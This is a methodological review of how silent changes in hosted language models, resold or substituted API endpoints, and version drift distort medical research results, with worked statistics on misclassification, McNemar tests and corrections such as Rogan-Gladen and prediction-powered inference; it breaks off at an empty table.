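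For longer replies, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. They tried the test on open-weight models that they had deliberately altered, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. It detected quantised and watermarked versions with a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it would miss a typical alteration in nearly a quarter of attempts. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as a model's work.)

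The test needs a reference sample, which researchers can generate at any time from an open-weight model's published weights. For a closed model, the only reference is earlier API output, which nobody can collect after the model has changed.

Other methods cost less, so researchers can use them for continuous monitoring. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the leading candidates. These numbers fluctuate around an average, and a lasting shift in the average suggests that something has changed. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned the probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one company.)

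Chauvin and colleagues (2026) test for changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, so that at temperature zero the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time. This makes the test very sensitive, but it works best at the lowest temperature, and several newer models no longer let users set the temperature.

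### How far a dated snapshot protects

The best evidence that snapshots stay unchanged comes from the log-probability monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues tested 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December and were observed for a combined 6.9 years. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes a year per endpoint, but it is evidence against the idea that OpenAI was constantly altering its API models.

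The monitoring could have missed smaller changes because it flagged a shift only if the test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The researchers chose this high threshold to avoid false alarms. The monitoring also checked just the first token of the reply to one meaningless prompt, so it would probably miss a new filter that reacts only to clinical content.

Whether a model changes may also depend on which company serves it. The researchers found one suspected change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure but none in the OpenAI snapshot over the same months. They cannot tell from their monitoring whether Microsoft changed the weights, the software or the hardware. Hospitals may choose Azure for privacy reasons, as the lung cancer team did for a second set of reports, on children with bone cancer. Health researchers should therefore record the service along with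 the model's name and, on Azure, the deployment as well.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a much larger shift in results under the same snapshot name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Another model answered tasks using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step. GPT-4o judged each answer against a standard one, and winning strategies became more likely to be used again. Liu measured how far preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual tasks, with zero meaning no carryover. The measure averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, which used the same protocol.

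Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but the statistics show only that the two batches differ, not why. Both batches went through api2d, a proxy service between the user and OpenAI, so the proxy may have changed the model or mishandled the requests. The exact zeros are also odd, because the experiment picks strategies at random, and even a judge with completely new preferences should leave small differences from run to run. Empty or unreadable replies from the judge would produce zeros, because the strategy weights would never change.

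A later result makes a lasting update by OpenAI less likely. On 27 June Liu used the same snapshot name through another service, DMXAPI, and the strong effect returned, with an average of 1.25 over five runs. To have caused the earlier June result, OpenAI would have had to change the snapshot and then change it back, or serve different versions by different routes. A fault on the first route explains the result at least as well. Liu takes the rerun as proof that the effect is not an artefact of the proxy and lists it as a completed replication on the official API, but states in the limitations section that nobody attempted one. Running the experiment through OpenAI's own API and the proxy on the same day would have separated the possible causes much better.

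### Resellers and hosts of open-weight models

Some proxies do not provide the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to commercial models without documenting where they send the requests. Researchers often use them because the official service is expensive or unavailable in their country. The team identified 17 such services in 187 academic papers and tested three of the services. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

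A gap that large could change the conclusion of a medical evaluation. The resellers may have swapped the model, but faults in their systems can also lower scores, so Zhang and colleagues compared the style of the replies with that of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this identity check. The method is probabilistic, but a paper that reports results for "Gemini" through such a service may describe another model.

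Open-weight models can also differ from their published versions when another company runs them. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers than the weights Meta had published. Some differed from the original as much as a completely different language model would. The researchers had allowed for two common levels of precision, so ordinary rounding of the weights to 16 bits does not explain the result. Although anyone could download the correct weights, customers could not directly see whether the company was using them.

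Such endpoints also change over time. In the hourly monitoring, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, but this exaggerates the difference between open-weight and other models because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year of observation, compared with about 1.1 at the other seven companies. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said that it made changes regularly.

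More recently, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using prompts that put a model near the border between two answers, and detected lasting changes at 8 of the endpoints. One change coincided with an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Requests under the old name still returned answers, so a research group that did not read the changelog could have missed the switch.

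Audits based on text alone can miss subtler substitutions. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the replies of quantised models from those of the originals, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself does not help much either, because the reply may give its family name but not its size or precision. A dishonest provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Researchers can make this harder by testing with prompts from their own study.

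A newer method is cheap enough for routine use. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five US cents. In tests on 16 models, it detected most cases in which one model had been completely replaced by another. It also raised alarms when only the model's settings had changed. These alarms are still useful for reproducibility, but a researcher cannot tell from the test whether the cause was a new model, a hidden prompt or something else.

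Contracts may limit this kind of checking. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine model providers had terms that either restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. They recommend legal protection for audits in the public interest. They also point out that the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps older versions available. Researchers who save the hash can later check that they are using an identical copy.

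## How much medical results have changed over time

To measure how much a change in a hosted model matters for medical research, researchers give the model the same medical questions or records on different dates and compare the answers. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early comparison that medical papers still cite, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) used OpenAI's API to send identical prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at a temperature of 0.1. On questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, a drop of 4.2 percentage points, although a figure caption in the paper gives 4.5. Between the two snapshots, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed.

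### Net accuracy and the answer change rate

The two figures differ because gains and losses cancel out in one and add up in the other. A gain is a question the model got wrong the first time and right the second, and a loss is the reverse. The model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't change accuracy.

Net change in accuracy = gains − losses

Answer change rate = gains + losses + changes from one wrong answer to another

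Chen and colleagues do not report gains and losses separately, but their two figures set limits on both. The table shows the extremes per 1,000 questions.

| | Fewest possible losses | Most possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Right in March, wrong in June | 42 | 82 |
| Wrong in March, right in June | 0 | 40 |
| One wrong answer to another | 80 | 0 |
| All changed answers | 122 | 122 |
| Net change in correct answers | −42 | −42 |

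The true numbers lie somewhere in between, since Chen and colleagues say the June version corrected some errors and made new ones. The contrast is sharper for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy fell by only 0.8 points even though 27.9% of its answers changed.

The figure that matters depends on how the model is used. Someone choosing a model to answer exam questions may care only about accuracy, but when a model labels patients, every changed answer alters the dataset.

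Accuracy can also change because a model starts giving one answer more often. In another of the tests, GPT-4 classified 1,000 numbers as prime or composite, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the numbers were prime, but the June version called almost all 1,000 composite. It would have scored nearly 100% on a list with no primes. Similarly, if a medical classifier starts answering "no" more often, its accuracy can rise or fall depending on how many patients have the condition, so researchers need to report sensitivity and specificity as well as accuracy.

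Formatting is another possible cause. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to put a "yes" or "no" in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but kept capitalising the word inside them. A program that accepts only the exact format would count such answers as wrong, and a researcher who saw only the score might think the model had lost medical knowledge.

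### Why a non-significant result does not mean stable answers

Researchers often compare two dates with McNemar's test, which looks only at the items that switched between right and wrong. With b gains and c losses, an approximate version of the test is:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the model has not changed, random variation should produce about as many gains as losses. A very uneven split is therefore evidence of a real change, even if nobody repeated the questions on the same day. An even split is much harder to interpret, because the test would not detect a change in half of the model's answers if gains and losses were equal.

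*Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* reports this problem with newer models. Three models looked for fractures in the same images twice, one month apart:

| Model | Accuracy, first and second test | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 83.0%, 77.8% | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.7%, 73.6% | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3%, 54.9% | 13 | 19 |

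McNemar's test found no significant change for any of the three models. The paper correctly interprets this to mean that answers didn't shift significantly in one direction, though many could still have changed. Claude changed its answer on 32 cases, more than either of the other models. Its accuracy rose, but its F1-score, which combines sensitivity with the share of reported fractures that are real, fell from 60.2% to 47.1%. It had probably become less likely to report a fracture.

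*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 191 questions for the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and December 2024. When the five answer options were included, correct answers rose from 168 to 179 (88.0% to 93.7%), with a p-value of 0.027. An exact McNemar test gives that p-value if 16 answers changed from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. In that case, 11% of the answers changed, almost twice the net improvement of 5.8 points.

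Without the options, the number of correct answers rose much further, from 130 to 156 (68.1% to 81.7%), but the paper reports a p-value of 1.00, which cannot be right. GPT-4 got 61 questions wrong in the first round, so at most 61 answers can have changed from wrong to right. The net gain was 26, so at most 35 can have changed from right to wrong, which makes at most 96 changes. Even with that many changes the p-value would be about 0.01, and with fewer it would be smaller, so the improvement was clearly significant.

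A significant improvement does not show that the model itself got better at medicine. Baskaran and colleagues used the ChatGPT website with "GPT-4" selected and web browsing on, and the Medical Schools Council publishes these questions online with worked answers, so some of the improvement could come from better web searching. Free-text scores may also have risen because the one doctor who judged most of those answers became more lenient over the 18 months. The researchers acknowledge that browsing could have inflated accuracy and that they cannot tell which change by the provider, if any, was responsible.

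### GPT-4 on recorded trial interviews

The Chinese trial study by Shi and colleagues is more relevant to research use, because its models did a job that trial staff normally do. To look for drift, the team had GPT-4 answer the same five questions in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025 about each of the 321 recordings from one hospital. The prompt contained instructions but no worked examples. Overall agreement compares GPT-4's answers with those of human readers across all four possible labels, while sensitivity and specificity use only the answers that the readers marked as a clear "yes" or "no".

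| Measure | GPT-4, September 2023 | GPT-4, January 2024 | GPT-4, April 2025 | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| Sensitivity | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% | 96.6% |

GPT-4's overall agreement was almost the same in April 2025 as in September 2023, but it missed more of the true "yes" answers (8.3%, up from 3.9%) and wrongly answered "yes" to fewer of the true "no" answers (2.5%, down from 9.2%). The rate of wrong "yes" answers had been 19.2% in January 2024. A trial that used GPT-4 throughout this period could have recorded too many events in one phase and missed more of them in another.

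All three measures differed significantly across the dates. The team did not report repeated runs on the same day, but random variation is unlikely to explain a ten-point fall in specificity followed by a rise of almost 17 points. The changes were also large compared with the effect of the prompt. Agreement ranged only from 86.0% to 87.6% when the team tried three prompts on the full set of 1,046 recordings.

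The cause of the change is less clear. Shi and colleagues say the three tests used different GPT-4 versions, but the main text gives only the months, not the snapshot names, and does not say whether they used a chat page or an API. OpenAI may have changed the model behind a constant name, or the team may have moved to a newer snapshot. The results show that "GPT-4" was not one stable model over those 19 months, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI updated a model without changing its name.

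The local model in the table is Fu-LLM, a version of Qwen2-7B that the team trained further. According to the abstract, it was more robust over time than GPT-4. However, the paper compares a single set of Fu-LLM results with GPT-4 results from all three dates, and gives no sign that anyone reran Fu-LLM later. The claim is plausible for a saved copy of the weights, but the experiment didn't test it.

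The fine-tuned Qwen2-7B's higher accuracy is mostly due to its extra training. Before that training, it agreed with the human readers on 72.5% of answers across all three hospitals, compared with 87.6% for GPT-4. On hospital stays, it agreed on only 25.0%. The team then trained it on real calls from the same three hospitals and thousands of rewritten or invented ones. They used fivefold cross-validation, training the model on four-fifths of the real data and testing it on the remaining fifth, until every recording had been in a test set. The model had therefore learned from similar calls before each test, while GPT-4 had not. Testing both on calls from a new hospital would show how much of the advantage remains.

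On calls from the third hospital, Fu-LLM agreed with the reference labels on 92.3% of answers, compared with 83.4% for four trainee radiologists. Each trainee had done only about 30 such interviews, so experienced staff might have done better. The reference labels record what people said on the phone, which is not always what happened. A trial committee had used medical records to establish who had undergone coronary angiography, an imaging test of the heart's arteries. Fu-LLM agreed with the committee on 53.2% of cases, and the human readers of the calls agreed with it on 56.4%. One likely reason for the low agreement is that the callers asked about "surgery", because participants might not have known the word "angiography".

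Shi and colleagues suggest accepting the model's "no" answers and having staff check only the "yes" answers, which would cut the number of answers to check by 57%. This would be risky with a model whose sensitivity can fall without warning. Staff would catch extra false alarms because they review every "yes", but they wouldn't see the additional events the model missed.

### New models mistaken for drift

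Several studies that compare results over time compare different models. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* tested GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024 on 1,041 exam questions. It then tested three newer models, but only on the questions that both earlier models had failed. That design can detect gains but not losses, because it leaves out every question that either earlier model had answered correctly.

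Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, compared older and newer named versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on all 600 questions of China's 2024 medical licensing exam. DeepSeek-R1 answered 552 correctly in March 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 546 correctly in February 2026. ChatGPT went from 523 with GPT-4o to 536 with GPT-5.2. Neither difference was significant. But anywhere from 6 to 102 of DeepSeek's answers could have switched between right and wrong and produced the same totals. The researchers also used a test that assumes the two sets of answers are unrelated, although the questions were identical. McKinney and colleagues recommend pairing answers case by case when comparing models, which would have shown how many switched.

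In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots how to manage 12 invented patients with thyroid nodules or thyroid cancer, in April 2024 and again in March 2025. ChatGPT changed 4 of its 12 answers, Copilot 5 and Gemini 7. Google had replaced Gemini 1.0 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the meantime, so Gemini's changes reflect a disclosed upgrade. The article lists a single version each for ChatGPT and Copilot, so their changes could be drift, but they could also be random variation, because the researchers report only one answer per scenario on each date.

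Some of those changes would not affect whether a patient received acceptable care. The guidelines allowed two options in five of the scenarios, and one of ChatGPT's changes was from one acceptable option to the other. ChatGPT and Copilot each agreed with the guidelines in 8 scenarios at first and 10 later, while Gemini agreed in 5 and then 6. Effraimidis and colleagues did no significance tests, and with 12 scenarios a difference of one or two answers could easily be due to chance.

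Providers sometimes release a new version under an old name, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 in 2024. Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025), in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, tested both releases, which they label July and October. Converting their percentages back into numbers of answers shows where the difference came from:

| Part of the benchmark | Questions | July release | October release | Change in correct answers |
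|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated research questions | 1,000 | 33.1% | 50.3% | +172 |
| Swedish exam for doctors | 535 | 83.7% | 86.0% | +12 |
| Emergency medicine | 464 | 94.6% | 90.7% | −18 |
| General medicine | 666 | 96.0% | 93.1% | −19 |
| Whole benchmark | 2,665 | 69.7% | 75.2% | +147 |

The overall score rose by 5.5 points only because of the translated research questions, which Moëll and colleagues consider the least reliable part of the benchmark. The answer to these questions is "yes", "no" or "maybe", and "yes" is correct disproportionately often, so a model can gain points by answering "yes" more often. On the other 1,665 questions, the October release gave 25 fewer correct answers than the July release. It did worse on emergency cases, which a hospital deciding whether to upgrade could not have seen from the overall score.

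The falls in emergency and general medicine are only modest evidence of a decline. The paper calls its error margins 95% intervals, but their size matches one standard error, so the real intervals are about twice as wide. Both falls are still somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. Formatting may account for part of both falls, because the benchmark marks an answer wrong if the model omits the option's letter or adds an explanation.

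Free-text diagnosis may be more sensitive to a change of version than multiple-choice questions are. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* compared gpt-4-0314 with gpt-4-0613, the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 that Chen and colleagues also tested. Correct diagnoses fell from 29 (38.6%) to 19 (25.3%), a drop of 13 percentage points, compared with about 4 on the licensing questions. The tasks differ in other ways, but a model can change its answer in many more ways when it writes a diagnosis than when it picks from a list.

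Reviews that combine many studies cannot isolate the effect of a model's version. Johnson and colleagues pointed out in their reply to Zhang that the usual statistics for differences between studies cannot separate this effect from those of the prompt, the patients or the task.

### How much results vary within days

*AI in respiratory care* tested six models on the same 60 yes-or-no questions every day for a week and found no trend in accuracy, though daily scores varied. ChatGPT-5 got between 54 and 58 questions right. Gemini 3 got between 51 and 56, a range of more than eight percentage points. Anyone who had tested Gemini 3 only on its best and worst days could have mistaken that variation for an improvement or a decline.

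Accuracy can swing even more on small sets of questions. *Evaluating AI performance in infectious disease education* reports that ChatGPT 3.5's accuracy on a meningitis case fell from 75% to 50% in 24 hours. The study averaged eight questions per case (160 questions across 20 cases), so one or two changed answers could account for the fall.

The bowel-disease study, *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, is more informative than most because it included a short interval as well as a long one. Besides the 51 yes-or-no questions, the researchers asked 51 multiple-choice questions on the same three dates:

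| Questions | Correct on day 0 | Correct on day 15 | Correct on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (51) | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| Multiple choice (51) | 46 | 47 | 43 |

On the multiple-choice questions, 6 answers switched between right and wrong in the first 15 days, and 10 switched in the following five and a half months. The 10 later switches are not strong evidence of drift, since 6 occurred in a period one-eleventh as long. Seven of the later switches were from right to wrong and 3 were from wrong to right, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The paper's counts of individual switches differ by one from some of its totals.

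The paper nevertheless emphasises that 10 of the 102 answers went from right to wrong, which it calls "answer degradation". Counting only losses will always make a model appear to get worse. Across both types of question, ChatGPT gave 93 correct answers on both day 0 and day 180. The paper also reports a kappa of only 0.18 for the multiple-choice answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and it can be low even when most answers agree, because two sets of mostly correct answers will often match by chance.

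At least one repeated test found no variation. *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 analysis of cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports* tested GPT-4's ability to identify signs of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in heart scan reports. The results of a retest in the summer of 2023 agreed completely with the first set. GPT-4's accuracy was only 83%, so it must have repeated its mistakes. Deciding whether a report indicates one particular disease may leave less room for variation than choosing a treatment, and the interval between tests was too short to say much about long-term drift.

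*Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* reports a larger change in the quality of GPT-4o's cancer treatment advice, of the kind that a hospital's tumour board gives after reviewing a patient's genetic results. The average quality score rose from 0.5 in August 2024 to 0.88 in August 2025. The researchers ran each case three times, which gives some idea of the ordinary variation, and the scores on the two dates did not overlap. However, they tested only four cases, deliberately chosen to differ in difficulty, so the average may not apply to other patients.

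Chen and colleagues measured both variation between runs and drift between versions in one of their non-medical tests, a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed. Variation between runs therefore explains at most about a quarter of that change, and the new version explains most of the rest.

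They did not report the same check for the medical licensing questions, so some of the 12.2% of GPT-4 answers that changed could be ordinary variation. Medical researchers could run this check by asking every question twice on each date. The UK study tested 191 questions with and without answer options on two dates, so the check would have added 764 prompts. Entering them by hand, each in a new chat, would have taken days, but a short program could send them all through an API.

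## How a model change alters a study's findings

A model can make two kinds of mistake about an interview. It can miss a real hospital stay, or it can report one that never happened. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well it avoids each mistake, and together with the true rate they determine the event rate a study will report:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

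The first part of the sum is the real events the model finds, and the second is the false events it adds. If a new version of the model has a different sensitivity or specificity, the reported rate can change even though nothing about the patients has changed.

### The same patients with three event rates

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in the invented interview study really went into hospital. The table shows what the study would report, given the sensitivity and specificity that Shi and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on each of three dates.

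| Date of GPT-4 test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real events found | False events added | Events reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 96.1% | 90.8% | 192 | 74 | 266 |
| January 2024 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 189 | 154 | 343 |
| April 2025 | 91.7% | 97.5% | 183 | 20 | 203 |

If a before-and-after study labeled 1,000 patients on the first date and another 1,000 on the second, and the true rate of hospital stays was 20% both times, it would report a 29% rise, from 26.6% to 34.3%. A standard test would give a p-value of about 0.0002, and a larger sample would make the false result look more certain. If a hospital had changed its discharge policy between the two dates, it might wrongly attribute the rise to the policy.

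The April 2025 total is close to the true count partly by luck, because the 17 missed events and 20 false ones nearly cancel out. Those 37 patients would still be labeled incorrectly.

These numbers are only an illustration, because the sensitivity and specificity come from GPT-4's combined answers to five questions, some harder than others. The team's own model, for example, had a specificity of 99.8% for deaths but 91.3% for hospital stays.

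False events matter even more when the outcome is rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows for online content moderation. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had gone into hospital, the study would report 109 events with the September 2023 figures and 207 with the January 2024 figures, but only 19 events in each total would be real.

### Correcting the rate

Researchers who know a model's sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

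true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the January 2024 figures, this gives (0.343 + 0.808 − 1) / (0.947 + 0.808 − 1) = 0.20, which is correct. If the group had instead corrected the January labels with figures from a September 2023 validation of GPT-4, the estimate would have been (0.343 + 0.908 − 1) / (0.961 + 0.908 − 1) = 0.289, or 28.9%. For the April 2025 labels, the September figures would give 12.8%, which is much further from the true 20% than the uncorrected 20.3%. A validation therefore applies only to the model version it tested.

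Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) say in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the sensitivity and specificity must be "transportable" to the main study, meaning that they also hold there. They point out that unsuitable figures can produce impossible answers. If the true rate were 5%, correcting the April 2025 labels with the September 2023 figures would give −2.6%. Researchers would notice that something was wrong with that result, but 12.8% and 28.9% both look plausible.

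Even suitable validation figures add uncertainty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced the estimated rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be close to zero or more than 9%. Most of the uncertainty came from the specificity estimate, which was based on only 32 people without HIV.

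### When errors differ between groups

Most studies compare groups, and an error that affects both groups equally distorts the comparison less. If one version labels everyone, with the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Suppose that 25% of one group and 15% of the other were admitted to hospital. With the January 2024 figures, the study would report 38.1% and 30.5%. The difference would fall from 10 percentage points to 7.6, and the ratio of the two rates from 1.67 to 1.25. The study might miss a real effect, but the errors would not systematically create one where none exists.

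Errors that are more common in one group than another, which epidemiologists call differential misclassification, can create a false effect. A model change causes this problem when different versions process each group's records. This can happen when researchers compare new patients with ones they labelled last year, or when each hospital in a study processes its own records at a different time.

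Camuffo and colleagues, citing work by Ludwig and others, explain that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to what the study is measuring. Suppose a trial has 500 patients in each arm and 100 real events in each. If the model adds 50 false events, all in one arm, it is still right about 95% of the patients, but that arm would appear to have 50% more events than the other.

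Randomisation protects against version changes if the trial enrols both arms over the same period and labels records as they arrive. Each version then handles a similar mix of patients from both arms. If the September 2023 version labelled half of each arm and the January 2024 version labelled the other half, a true rate of 20% would appear as about 30.4% in both arms. This protection disappears if staff process one arm before the other.

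Randomisation also can't guarantee equal errors in both arms if the treatment changes what patients say. In the Chinese trial, Shi and colleagues found that their model's agreement with human readers about medication was associated with the treatment group, though they tested many associations and this one could be due to chance. The overall figures did not show this association, because agreement across all five questions was almost the same in the two arms (93.4% and 93.9%). For hospital stays, agreement was associated with which hospital had made the call.

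In a study without randomisation, researchers can avoid version differences by collecting all the records before labelling them with a single model snapshot. Processing the records in random order would also spread any temporary fault evenly across the groups. Neither step helps if the text differs between groups, for example because one hospital writes much shorter notes.

Such errors changed the finding of a cancer study, although the labels came from diagnosis codes and not a language model. *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (Xie, Simpson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether, among 1,026 patients who received immunotherapy, those with an existing autoimmune disease had more immune-related side effects. Based on the codes, their risk was 53% higher (hazard ratio 1.53, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.09). When clinicians reviewed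 every chart, the hazard ratio was 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29), which is no clear difference.

The codes for autoimmune disease agreed with the charts for 92.2% of patients, but they identified only 26.3% of the 80 patients who had the disease, and about half of the patients they flagged did not have it. The false association may have arisen because patients who see doctors more often collect more codes of every kind, including codes for the disease and the side effects.

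### How multi-step pipelines break

Many studies process each text in several steps. For example, one request might pick out the passages about hospital care, a second might classify them, and a script might then convert the reply into a 0 or a 1. If a new version of the model misses the relevant passage in the first step, the second step cannot classify it, however accurate that step is.

A change in format can remove real events from the data as well as lower a test score. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, notes that a reply with sound reasoning but the wrong format may cause no visible problem until the next program tries to use it. Even then, the program may not fail. For example, a script might record every reply other than "hospitalised" as a non-event. If a new version of the model adds an explanation to one in ten of its "hospitalised" replies, the study loses a tenth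 of its events without any error message.

Models can also return labels that a study did not plan for. In *From Narratives to Numbers*, Fan, Visokay and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to assign causes of death from "verbal autopsies", which are interviews with relatives of people who died, often outside the health system. GPT-4 labelled 1,503 of the 6,763 deaths "unclassified", which was not one of the study's five categories. This was sensible, because those narratives contained no useful information. The most common one recorded only that the interviewee had thanked the interviewer. But if a later version guessed a cause for each of these deaths, the distribution of causes would change.

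New refusals have the same effect as a stricter safety filter. If a new version refused to process 40 of the 1,000 interviews, and 30 of those patients had been in hospital, the true rate of hospital stays among the remaining 960 would be 17.7% instead of 20%.

A model change can also alter how many events a study counts. Some studies ask the model to score each patient and count an event when the score reaches a cut-off, such as 70 out of 100. If a new version gives everyone five more points, patients who used to score between 65 and 69 are also counted as events. Researchers could easily overlook this if they evaluate the model with the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of accuracy that depends only on how the model ranks patients.

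Forcing replies into a fixed structure prevents many format errors, but the labels can still be wrong. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, used a fixed structure when they had four models classify messages from economics experiments, and only 0.06% of about 703,000 requests failed.

### How often conclusions change

The largest test of whether model labels change a study's conclusions comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks, using at least five prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with human labels and again with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They use "LLM hacking" to mean a wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings,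 even if the researchers made that choice in good faith.

GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels failed to show it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues combine these errors into an overall risk that weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally. The risk was 31% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the smallest models, and 53% for random labels.

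Someone could also easily cheat by choosing the model and prompt that give the result they want. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

The 31% probably overstates the risk for a well-planned study. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, which is not how most researchers choose their questions. A p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 also counts as a changed conclusion, and the errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. But errors remained common far from the threshold, so borderline results explain only some of them.

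Baumann and colleagues compared different models and prompts, not successive versions of one model. A provider that replaces a snapshot also changes the model researchers are using, although two versions of GPT-4 are probably more alike than GPT-4o and a small Llama model.

More recent models may be less sensitive to the prompt. Camuffo and colleagues found that small choices, such as the wording of a prompt or which model to use, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. In contrast, Çelebi and Penczynski found that the formatting and wording of a detailed prompt had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, though they did affect the open-weight Qwen 3.5 models. The choice of model still explained most of the variation in accuracy when the task was to recognise promises. Çelebi and Penczynski measured only agreement with human labels, and only on messages where two people had agreed, so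 their results do not show whether a study's conclusions would be stable.

Fan and colleagues tested how the choice of model affects the estimated relationship between age and cause of death. With two older text classifiers, the estimates were far from those based on the true causes. The estimates from GPT-4 were closer, but so were those from the classifier with the lowest F1-score. A model's F1-score is therefore a poor guide to whether the study's result will be right.

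### Combining model labels with a human-checked sample

Fan and colleagues corrected these estimates with a method called prediction-powered inference. Researchers have people check a random sample of the records, measure how far the model's labels are off in that sample, and subtract the error from the result for the full dataset. For an event rate, the formula is:

corrected rate = rate from model labels − (rate from model labels in the sample − rate from human labels in the sample)

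Suppose people check 200 of the 1,000 interviews that the January 2024 version labelled. They would expect to find about 31 false events and 2 missed ones, so the model's rate in the sample is 14.3 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 34.3% gives the correct rate of 20%. In the verbal autopsy study, the same approach brought every model's estimates back in line with the true causes of death.

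If the sample is drawn at random from the whole dataset, the correction works for the overall rate even if the model changed partway through without anyone noticing. To compare two periods, the researchers need a separate sample from each.

The correction removes bias but leaves some random error, which varies by model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides formulas for comparing the methods. The table applies them to the interview study, with 200 interviews checked, and shows the standard error of the estimated rate in percentage points (lower is better).

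| Method | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
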